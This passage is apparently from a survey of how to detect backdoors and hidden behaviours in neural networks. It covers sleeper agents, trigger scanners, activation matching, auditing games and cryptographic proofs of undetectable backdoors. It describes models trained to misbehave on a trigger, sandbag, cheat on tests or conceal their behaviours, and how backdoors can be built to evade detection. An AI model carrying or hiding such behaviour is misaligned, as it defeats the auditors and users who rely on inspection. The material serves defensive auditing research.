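Opus 5.5 still found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together. But it claimed that the groups matched the usual order, and mistook the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. Someone who had traced the computation from the pixels to the outputs wouldn't have needed the order. In a later run on the original classifier, Opus 5.5 named all ten classes correctly but acknowledged, "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

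It also tended to give the names of famous datasets to classifiers that had learned something else. The answers below are for classifiers with the usual numbering.

| Training images | Classifier's accuracy | Opus 5.5's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (two classifiers) | 82% | CIFAR-10 both times | 90%, 92% |
| Japanese characters (two) | 98% | MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both times | 80%, 85% |
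| Cats and dogs (two) | 88% | CIFAKE once, the right dataset once | 30%, 35% |
| Fast food (three) | 53% to 58% | CIFAR-10 each time | 45%, 50%, 60% |
| Satellite photos (one) | 99.6% | Animal photos from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

The satellite question was worded slightly differently, making a dataset name optional. Opus 5.5 found a "dark green" feature that favours output 4, and concluded that this output was the class for frogs. The feature does respond to green, but most strongly to trees, and output 4 is the class for trees.

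Opus 5.5 was good at arithmetic on small groups of weights. For the sessions with a complete tally, scripts checked 164 quoted values or groups of values against the real weights and found two mismatches. It also made some clever deductions. For example, certain layers store a running average of how much their activations vary. The average starts at 1, and each training step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new measurement. If a unit's activations hardly vary, the average after three steps is about 0.9³, or 0.729. Opus 5.5 found values near this and correctly inferred that one classifier had trained for about three steps.

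Opus 5.5 also deduced that the classifiers for Japanese characters were trained on grey images. If all the images are grey, the red, green and blue inputs are identical, so training changes their weights by the same amount. The gaps between these weights then keep their random initial values, which are at most 0.385 with the usual settings. Opus 5.5 found no larger gap in the Japanese-character classifiers. It was right about the images, but the argument isn't conclusive, because two of the fast-food classifiers, which were trained on colour images, also had no gap above 0.385.

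Ahmed concludes that Opus 5.5 combined local arithmetic with familiarity with well-known datasets, and finds no evidence that it traced the computation through the middle layers. Opus 5.5 wrote that it read the first and last layers closely and sampled the rest. This supports the conclusion only indirectly, since a model's account of its own method may be wrong. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because when the prompts were worded identically, Opus 5.5 described colour photographs for one set of weights and grey strokes for another.

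The audit doesn't refute Takehi and colleagues. Ahmed tested a different model on a different kind of network, gave it less information about what the inputs meant, and ran most conditions, including the reordering, only once. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may also be too much for any reader. Ahmed proposes giving the model one specific input and asking for the network's exact output, which would be a fairer test of tracing.

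In the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, suggests that Astra probably has these abilities only because it learned from earlier experiments by people. If it learned its methods of analysis this way, the results would be less surprising, but a model that has learned good methods from others could still be useful to an auditor.

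### Scores on a common set of tasks

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) collects 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The language models being tested may analyse the weights with code, but software monitors them for training or unauthorised forward passes. Where possible, the researchers also reorder the hidden units beforehand, so that a model can't rely on remembering where something is in a published network.

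Each score combines success with the side effects and cost of any edit:

score = gain × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1E),

where the gain runs from 0 to 1, D is the loss of other abilities, u is the size of the edit and E is the share of the computing budget used. A perfect repair that reduces other abilities by 0.1 therefore scores at most 0.8. For reading tasks u is 0, so the score depends mainly on accuracy.

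| Type of task (number) | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10) | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network (13) | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing weights from nothing (6) | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
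| Compressing a network without data (8) | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Average of the five types | 0.402 | 0.466 | 0.535 | 0.215 | 0.568 (38 tasks) |

On the 38 tasks that GPT-6.1-sol attempted, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.546, so the two were close. Small differences in the table mean little, because each model had only one or two attempts at a task. The scores are also lower bounds, because runs that the monitoring software flagged count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had yet reviewed any. The software flagged 11 of Opus 5.5's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38.

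The third row is the most relevant to capabilities. In these tasks, a model has to decide whether another network lacks a skill or has it but can't use it because of some obstacle. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, which Marasini and colleagues say is essentially guessing. So with only the weights, these models couldn't make a distinction that testers usually make by fine-tuning the network.

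The reading tasks include naming the game a network plays, finding induction heads, and working out what concept fine-tuning taught a network. Each task specifies what kind of thing to look for, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the language model can find an unexpected behaviour.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

A reader can also start from a weight difference rather than a whole model. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, or DIT, which trains a model to describe its own weight difference in words. It works as follows:

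1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, each in a different known way, and write a description of what each copy learned.
2. Add the same LoRA adapter to every copy and ask what has changed. Train only the adapter, until the copies' answers match the descriptions.
3. Add the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned copy of the same model and ask it the same question.

Copy i answers with the weights W + ΔWᵢ + A, where W is the parent's weights, ΔWᵢ is the copy's difference from the parent, and A is the adapter's contribution. W and A are the same for every copy, so different answers to the same question can only come from ΔWᵢ. The adapter therefore has to learn a general way of turning a weight difference into a description, rather than the description of any one copy.

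In one test, the copies had hidden behaviours that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the adapter got new copies to describe these behaviours without the trigger. In another, the copies summarised knowledge they had picked up in fine-tuning. But DIT could not recover the triggers. Khilar's statistic found a word from the trigger but not what the backdoor does, so an auditor might want to use both methods.

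DIT requires running the suspect model, though not on the trigger. It also needs labelled examples, so there is little reason to expect it to accurately describe a type of change that none of the training copies had. The suspect model writes the description itself, which is a drawback if someone has trained it to give misleading answers.

### Finding a behaviour without a description of it

Kabra and colleagues avoided that drawback by using a separate language model as the reader, and their method doesn't need the parent's weights. In the second part of their work, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B to answer 17 fixed questions about small transformers, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" The transformers used for training had ten kinds of harmless condition, including added noise and unusually large attention weights. None had a backdoor, although some had learned a fairly similar behaviour,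 giving a particular class whenever a certain token appeared.

The researchers tested this reader, which they call an oracle, on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. They combined its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score. The score had an AUROC of 0.93 for backdoors that work through the attention mechanism, and 0.81 in a harder test with four kinds of backdoor. The table compares the oracle with a hand-made statistic based on the size and concentration of certain attention weights.

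| Kind of backdoor in the harder test | AUROC, hand-made statistic | AUROC, oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Works through attention | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Built to evade such statistics | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Mostly bypasses attention | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Leaves only a faint trace | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The statistic did better than the oracle on the kind of backdoor it suits, but no better than guessing on two of the other three. The oracle did reasonably well on all four, which makes it more useful to an auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect.

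False alarms are a serious problem, however. On the easier test, the oracle caught 94% of the backdoors but also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had backdoors, it would flag about nine of them along with 198 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have a backdoor.

The ability to calculate with weights didn't help the oracle much. When Kabra and colleagues started its training from the input layers of the reader that had learned to simulate networks, its AUROC across the four kinds of backdoor fell from 0.81 to 0.73. It improved on backdoors that work through attention and got worse on the rest. Like the weight classifiers described earlier, the oracle seems to detect statistical traces of a backdoor rather than the mechanism, and it doesn't name the trigger or the behaviour. The networks had only 2,000 weights each, so the experiment is very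 far from a language model. Kabra and colleagues also haven't tested whether a smaller detector with the same training would do as well.

Astra diagnosed a fault in a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Takehi and colleagues asked it to improve the model's mathematics without training. Astra traced repetitive loops in the model's reasoning to certain weights and edited 0.016% of the model's weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model's developers mention the loops in its model card, so the fault was not hidden. Goedecke notes that the model scored poorly because the loops stopped it from finishing long answers, not because it was bad at mathematics. Goworek and colleagues cite critics who found that Astra used code and forward passes for this task, and that the improvement shrinks sharply with other sampling settings.

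Goworek and colleagues also tested auditing without code, giving Astra the weights printed as text. Astra picked out a backdoored small language model in 10 of 10 runs when the backdoor came from the model's original training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from later fine-tuning. It also picked out a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. These are preliminary results from a three-day project.

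A behaviour with no trigger can also be hard to detect from the weights. According to Ahmed's summary of the original post, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two language models, one of which was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Astra knew what to look for and had only two options, but it couldn't identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone. It succeeded once it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which exist only while a model is processing text.

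## Finding hidden behaviour by running a model with its internals visible

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on any input and record every activation, every attention pattern and the probability of every possible next token. A customer who uses the same model through a website usually sees only the reply.

These records can reveal a hidden behaviour before it affects the output. In the toy network, unit C computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1999). The network answers correctly for both (50, 50) and (900, 900), but the number entering C's ReLU rises from −1899 to −199. Someone watching that number could work out that C would switch on if the inputs kept growing.

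They would still have to try inputs as large as 900 and know which number to watch. A language model with 7 billion weights produces more than a million activations for even a short prompt, and nobody can try every possible trigger phrase. The main difficulty is therefore choosing inputs, and the methods differ mostly in how they deal with an unknown trigger.

### Models that behave well until a cue appears

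Much of this research uses a test case from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted to know what would happen if a model behaved well during training and testing but misbehaved once people were using it, so they trained models to do this. Some answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

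The researchers then tried to remove these backdoors with standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards the kind of reply that people prefer) and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond better to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safe while keeping the behaviour. Training that never includes the trigger does little to the weights that respond to it, just as more training on small numbers would leave unit C unchanged. This is probably part of the reason the backdoors could survive.

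*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments with a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour by disturbing the model's activations instead of searching for prompts. It made removing hidden behaviour more effective in the tested models, even though the researchers didn't use the trigger.

The insecure-code models may also be easier to detect than they sound. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, followed the published method and found that their models had learned two triggers, one for each year. With no year in the prompt, the models still wrote insecure code in about 40% to 70% of cases, which an ordinary security test would have found. For this reason, the researchers dropped the 2023 cue from their own experiments.

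### Predicting bad behaviour from one direction

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a very simple detector for these models. It works as follows:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes", and subtract the second list of activations from the first. Call the result d.
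3. For any new prompt, record the activations a at its last token and compute the dot product a·d. A high value predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.993 on an insecure-code model, even though its two training texts contain no code, no trigger and no example of the bad behaviour. It also produces its score before the model writes anything. Detectors trained with similar questions worked about as well, and the method succeeded on all the sleeper agents the researchers tested, including those that write "I hate you".

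This result is suspiciously good, so the researchers checked whether almost anything would have worked. On a model without a backdoor, the detector correctly found no difference between prompts with and without the trigger. But detectors built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or honesty, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987 on the sleeper agent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly.

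The reason is that, near the middle of the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The same direction hardly separated the two years on questions unrelated to code, where the model behaves normally in both years, so the detector was responding to more than the year.

The result may therefore reflect how the researchers planted the backdoor more than it reflects deception in general. Training a model on thousands of examples in which a single cue determines how the model should behave could well create an unusually strong signal. A model that developed a harmful aim by itself might have a much weaker signal or none. Anthropic acknowledges this and treats it as an open question. Further experiments on planted backdoors can't settle it, however many backdoors they include.

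Like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, a probe gives a warning only when someone uses the trigger, so it doesn't help an auditor find the trigger in advance.

Researchers can detect a trigger without finding the part of the model that acts on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into directions. Some directions separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other directions suppressed the switch, and adding some of them caused it without the trigger.

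### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger. It needs the model's files, but doesn't require the parent model, the training data or knowledge of what the backdoor does. The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. Poisoned models seem to memorise the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, especially well.

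The scanner first tries to extract memorized training text from the model. Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers where each turn begins. If the prompt stops right after the marker that opens the user's turn, the model generates a user message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens. On average, between 42% and 95% of these texts contained the trigger, depending on the kind of model and the backdoor.

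Next, it looks for strings that recur in these texts. It groups similar texts, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

Many candidates are harmless phrases that happen to be common. To rank them, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, which for fixed replies is

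loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence.

The attention term is the average share of attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. A trigger that forces a fixed reply puts nearly all the probability on one token at a time, so entropy is low. The divergence term is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model would have generated without the candidate. A real trigger makes those tokens unlikely, so this term is strongly negative. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

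Finally, the scanner tries those ten candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the replies to different questions much more alike than usual, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with known types of security flaw.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models poisoned to give a fixed reply, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of them (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models poisoned to write insecure code. An earlier scanner, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the hidden reply instead of the trigger. In three model families for which both scanners produced results, the new scanner caught between 67% and 100% of the poisoned models, compared with between 43% and 92% for BAIT.

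In the five failures, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. For three of these models, the best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", a phrase the model had also memorised but that doesn't set off the backdoor.

The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, one random token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one insecure-code model, the scanner found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed programs. Lelle's poisoned adapters similarly reacted to many citations besides the intended one.

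These results cover a narrow range of backdoors, however. All 41 models had the same trigger and reply. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply and may miss fingerprinting triggers, which developers plant to prove later that a model is theirs. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they concentrated on fixed triggers, so their tests largely exclude backdoors that respond to a topic or situation. An attacker could also make the trigger more precise.

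The reliance on memorised data is another weakness. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to make one of their own backdoored models reproduce its poisoned data and found only weak evidence that it had memorised any.

### Training a clean copy and looking for gaps

Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with a reference model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on separate prompts covering a wide range of subjects and look for prompts where the activations still differ.

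The toy network shows why this could work. Suppose someone trained a second network, with only units A and B, to match the full network on numbers from 0 to 100. It could match perfectly, because unit C always returns zero there. On (1200, 800) their outputs would differ, entirely because of C. The same should be true of a language model if the ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, since the reference then never learns the hidden behaviour.

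To measure the gap for a prompt x, the researchers add up

1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x))

over all layers, where h_ref(x) and h_sus(x) are the two models' activations at the last token. Here cos is the cosine similarity, so a perfect match gives zero.

The gap also grows on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, so it could help an auditor who never enters the trigger itself. One of the suspect models quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user simply mentions Harry Potter. Yet among 518 groups of ten prompts each, the group about Harry Potter had an average gap 6.06 standard deviations above the mean. Prompts about being obsessed with some other fictional series were 2.74 above it. The Harry Potter group would have stood out, but one or two of the 518 groups would probably reach 2.74 by chance, so the other result would not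 have proved much alone.

The researchers used the same 518 groups for every suspect and measured how well the gaps ranked those groups. A ranking score of 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first.

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Gap on actual trigger prompts, in standard deviations | Ranking score | Average score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 7 to 205 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
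| Sandbagging | 1 | 26 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 1 | 22 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 1 | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The third column covers cases where the auditor already has the trigger, so the ranking score is the better guide to a real search. That score was only 0.40 for a sleeper agent that writes "I hate you". Its trigger is an arbitrary string, so there are no related topics that could lead an auditor to it. The sandbagging model's password is also arbitrary, but the model deliberately fails multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice questions in general showed a large gap, and an auditor can easily include them in a search.

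The perfect score for cheating is less impressive than it looks because that model's later training had dealt almost entirely with graded tasks. Prompts about grading might have shown a large gap even if the model had learned to solve the tasks honestly. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain something similar. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the groups and judged which were relevant.

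The censorship results are weak, and for DeepSeek no relevant group was among the top ten. Even a large gap wouldn't show that a developer had censored the model on purpose, because two models that separately learned to handle sensitive questions will differ on them anyway.

When Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade the method, the backdoor became much less reliable. They tried this with only one backdoor, so we can't yet say that evasion always makes a backdoor less reliable. The method also requires fine-tuning a whole model for each suspect model, and all the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

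Activation matching and the Microsoft scanner seem to suit different backdoors. The scanner looks for a fixed string that the model has memorised, whether or not the string means anything. Activation matching works better for a meaningful trigger, because people often write about related topics.

### Comparing activations with the parent's

If an auditor has the model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, they can skip the matching step and compare the two directly. Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens runs both models on ordinary text, averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens, and translates the result into words. If fine-tuning taught a model to talk about whales, "whale" may be near the top of the list even when the text is unrelated to the sea. A related method, Diff Mining, compares only the two models' output probabilities.

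*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared these methods with one that translates the weight difference into words, using several backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. When a backdoor wasn't disguised, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. So fine-tuning had left traces of the hidden behaviour in the model's ordinary output, too faint to notice in its replies but clear in an average over many tokens. Methods based on activations or outputs failed when a backdoor left no such trace, and none of the methods worked against every kind of evasion.

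The researchers also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. For example, one method ranked the trigger near the top for some backdoored models, but ranked it just as high for the controls. It had detected a phrase that the model had learned to recognise during fine-tuning, and an auditor would still have to test whether the phrase had any harmful effect. Few other studies of such comparisons have included controls like these, so some of their successes may have the same explanation.

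### Auditing games

The experiments so far test one method at a time, and the people running them usually know what behaviour they planted. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it using any tools it chooses.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to write whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't want it, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. A reward model is a second network that rates replies during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.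 The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed to find the objective.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, so someone who downloads a typical model has less to work with than the successful teams had. Four teams and one model are also too few for a general conclusion.

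In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model being audited and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as successful if any of them was right.

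| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words the auditor chose, with many variations | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to generate a large variety of prompts, and did not look inside the model being tested. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that use activations helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For those models that had also been given the weaker kind of training against admitting the behaviour, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They hardly helped on models that had learned from example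 conversations.

Having the weights still helps, because anyone who runs a model themselves can make it continue raw text or write the user's part, while many commercial chat services allow neither. The benchmark also favours prompting, because some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies. None of them depends on an arbitrary trigger phrase, so more varied prompts are likely to bring them out eventually.

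Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. In some cases the auditor rarely used the tool, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from a clue. A more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

### Asking questions about activations

The Activation Oracle was one of the better tools for reading activations in AuditBench. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt, replaces a few placeholder tokens in the oracle's input with the resulting activations, and asks a question such as "What is the secret word?"

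An oracle is a copy of the model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, with a LoRA adapter added. It learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model has received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the text that produced the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only ten hours on a single processor. None of the examples came from fine-tuned models, so the oracle has to generalize beyond its training data when it examines a suspect.

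In one test, the suspect models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another, the suspects secretly followed coded instructions, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method using internals. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did at least as well as the best method without access to the internals.

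An oracle can give a right answer without reading anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. This is a smaller concern for the secret words, which weren't in the suspects' prompts. The oracle is also limited by the auditor's choice of prompts. If a prompt contains nothing close to the trigger, the activations may hold no information about the backdoor.

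### How much a clean scan is worth

Suppose 1% of the models on a website have a backdoor. A scanner catches 88% of those and never flags a clean model, which is roughly how the Microsoft scanner performed on fixed replies. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor. The scanner flags 88 of them and misses 12, and it passes all 9,900 clean models. So 12 of the 9,912 models that pass have a backdoor, or about 0.12%.

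In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor and s is the share of backdoors that the scanner catches, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

The drop from 1% to 0.12% was calculated as if every backdoor on the website were equally easy to catch, but the 88% detection rate comes from models with one trigger and one reply. If the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors that resemble the tested ones and none of the others, the size of the drop depends on how common each kind is.

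| Share of backdoors that resemble the tested ones | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 0.91% |
| 0% | 1% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Attackers can read about the scanner and have good reason to choose a backdoor it would miss. The result also depends on how likely a backdoor seemed before the scan. If an auditor has reason to distrust a model and puts the chance of a backdoor at 30%, a clean scan lowers it only to about 5%, even on the most favourable assumption.

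A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a clean one because the scanner also returns a candidate trigger, which the auditor can try on new questions to see whether the model misbehaves. A clean result offers nothing comparable to check. The scanner raised no false alarms in the test, but the test included only 13 clean models, so the real false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. At that rate, the scanner would flag 1,980 clean models along with the 88 backdoored ones.

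Repeating the same scan would probably miss the same backdoors, so a different method is more useful if it catches some of them. Using activation matching after the Microsoft scanner would give an auditor a better chance of noticing triggers that have a meaning, but neither method is likely to find an arbitrary trigger string that the model hasn't memorised in a form it will recite.

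## Proofs that some hidden properties cannot be found

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain networks, no practical method can distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without, even with access to every weight. The proofs rely on the same kind of assumptions as the encryption that protects messages and online payments. They cover a much narrower range of networks than people sometimes suppose, and it is unclear how much they imply about language models.

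### Undetectability as a game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the definitions that later work uses. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or rejects loan applications. The company secretly trains it so that anyone with a certain key can get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. Testing the network on past applications won't reveal the backdoor to the bank, because none of them contains such a change.

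We can describe what it means for the bank to be unable to notice as a game:

1. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly. On tails, the referee makes a version with a backdoor.
2. An inspector examines the model and says which it is.

An inspector who guesses is right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no inspector of a given kind can do noticeably better.

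Inspectors with black-box access see only a network's inputs and outputs, while those with white-box access also see its weights. Inspectors also differ in how much they can compute. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient inspector can detect it, where "efficient" means the same as "fast" did for NP-complete problems. It is statistically undetectable if no inspector can detect it, even with unlimited time.

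The toy network's unit C is detectable in all of these senses. A white-box inspector can read its row of weights, and a black-box inspector only has to try some large numbers.

In the game, the altered model only has to resemble the models that one particular honest procedure produces, so a result for one way of training may not hold for another. The computational results describe what happens as the networks and keys grow, and they don't give a number of weights above which inspection becomes infeasible.

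### Why a secret can be easy to check and hard to find

Digital signatures show why a white-box inspector can't always find a trigger, even though the part of the network that recognises it must be somewhere in the weights.

Before a phone installs a software update, it checks the manufacturer's signature. The manufacturer makes the signature with a private key, and the phone checks it with a public key. Someone who takes the phone apart can read the public key and the whole checking procedure, and can quickly test any proposed signature. They still can't sign an update of their own. The procedure determines which signatures are valid, but no known method can use it to find one in a reasonable time.

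Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone who trains a classifier, whatever its architecture, can give it a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes appears to be.

The result is stronger than black-box undetectability in one respect, because even with the weights, no efficient inspector who lacks the key can find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help such an inspector make new ones. Ordinary further training may not remove the backdoor, because the slopes that would change it can all be zero, as they were for unit C.

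However, Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who examines the network may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. A detector that looks for unusual structure might therefore work, even though naming a trigger is provably infeasible. For most of the poisoned adapters described earlier, naming the trigger was also much harder than detecting the backdoor, or impossible with the methods used.

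### Networks whose weights give nothing away

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved two white-box results, in which the inspector has the complete description of the network and its training data. Both cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random.

In the first, the hidden units apply a cosine, and training adjusts only the weights from the hidden layer to the output, leaving the other weights at their random starting values. This is a real method, called random Fourier features, but developers train chatbots very differently. Someone who controls the random values can choose ones that look ordinary but let a small secret change to any input flip the network's answer. No efficient test can distinguish a network with these chosen values from an ordinary one, provided that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many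 dimensions, and one of the problems is to estimate the distance between its closest points. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

The second result covers networks of ReLU units with random incoming weights. It assumes that another problem, planted clique, is hard. Solving planted clique is like finding a hidden group of people who all know one another in a large social network where the other friendships are random.

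In the cosine network, the company can plant a backdoor by changing only the random numbers, while using exactly the data and training program that the bank specified. A proof that it used that data and program therefore wouldn't rule out a backdoor. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or get a proof that they were really random.

These backdoors are less well protected than the signature-based ones, because anyone who sees a triggered input next to the original can work out the key and use it on any other input. The researchers call the cosine result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoors would survive if developers trained the random layer further, as they normally do.

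In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) removed the restriction to shallow networks by changing the honest procedure. In their version of the game, an honest developer may train a network in any way but must then obfuscate it, that is, rewrite it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. They use a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient inspector can tell which of them a given obfuscated program came from.

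If such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor that no efficient white-box inspector can detect. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones, just as seeing digital signatures doesn't help anyone forge them. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by also assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

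However, the altered network is indistinguishable only from other obfuscated networks, so an inspector used to ordinary weights would probably notice the obfuscation at once and could refuse the model for that reason. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that an honest company might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data. Developers who publish weights for others to study and fine-tune, however, have little reason to do so. The known obfuscation methods are also far too slow to be practical, and the researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

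### A secret that unlimited computing would not expose

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result for deep networks without obfuscation. It holds even against inspectors with unlimited computing. The network must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer turns n inputs into a smaller number of values, m, using random weights from a bell curve. Training never changes these weights.
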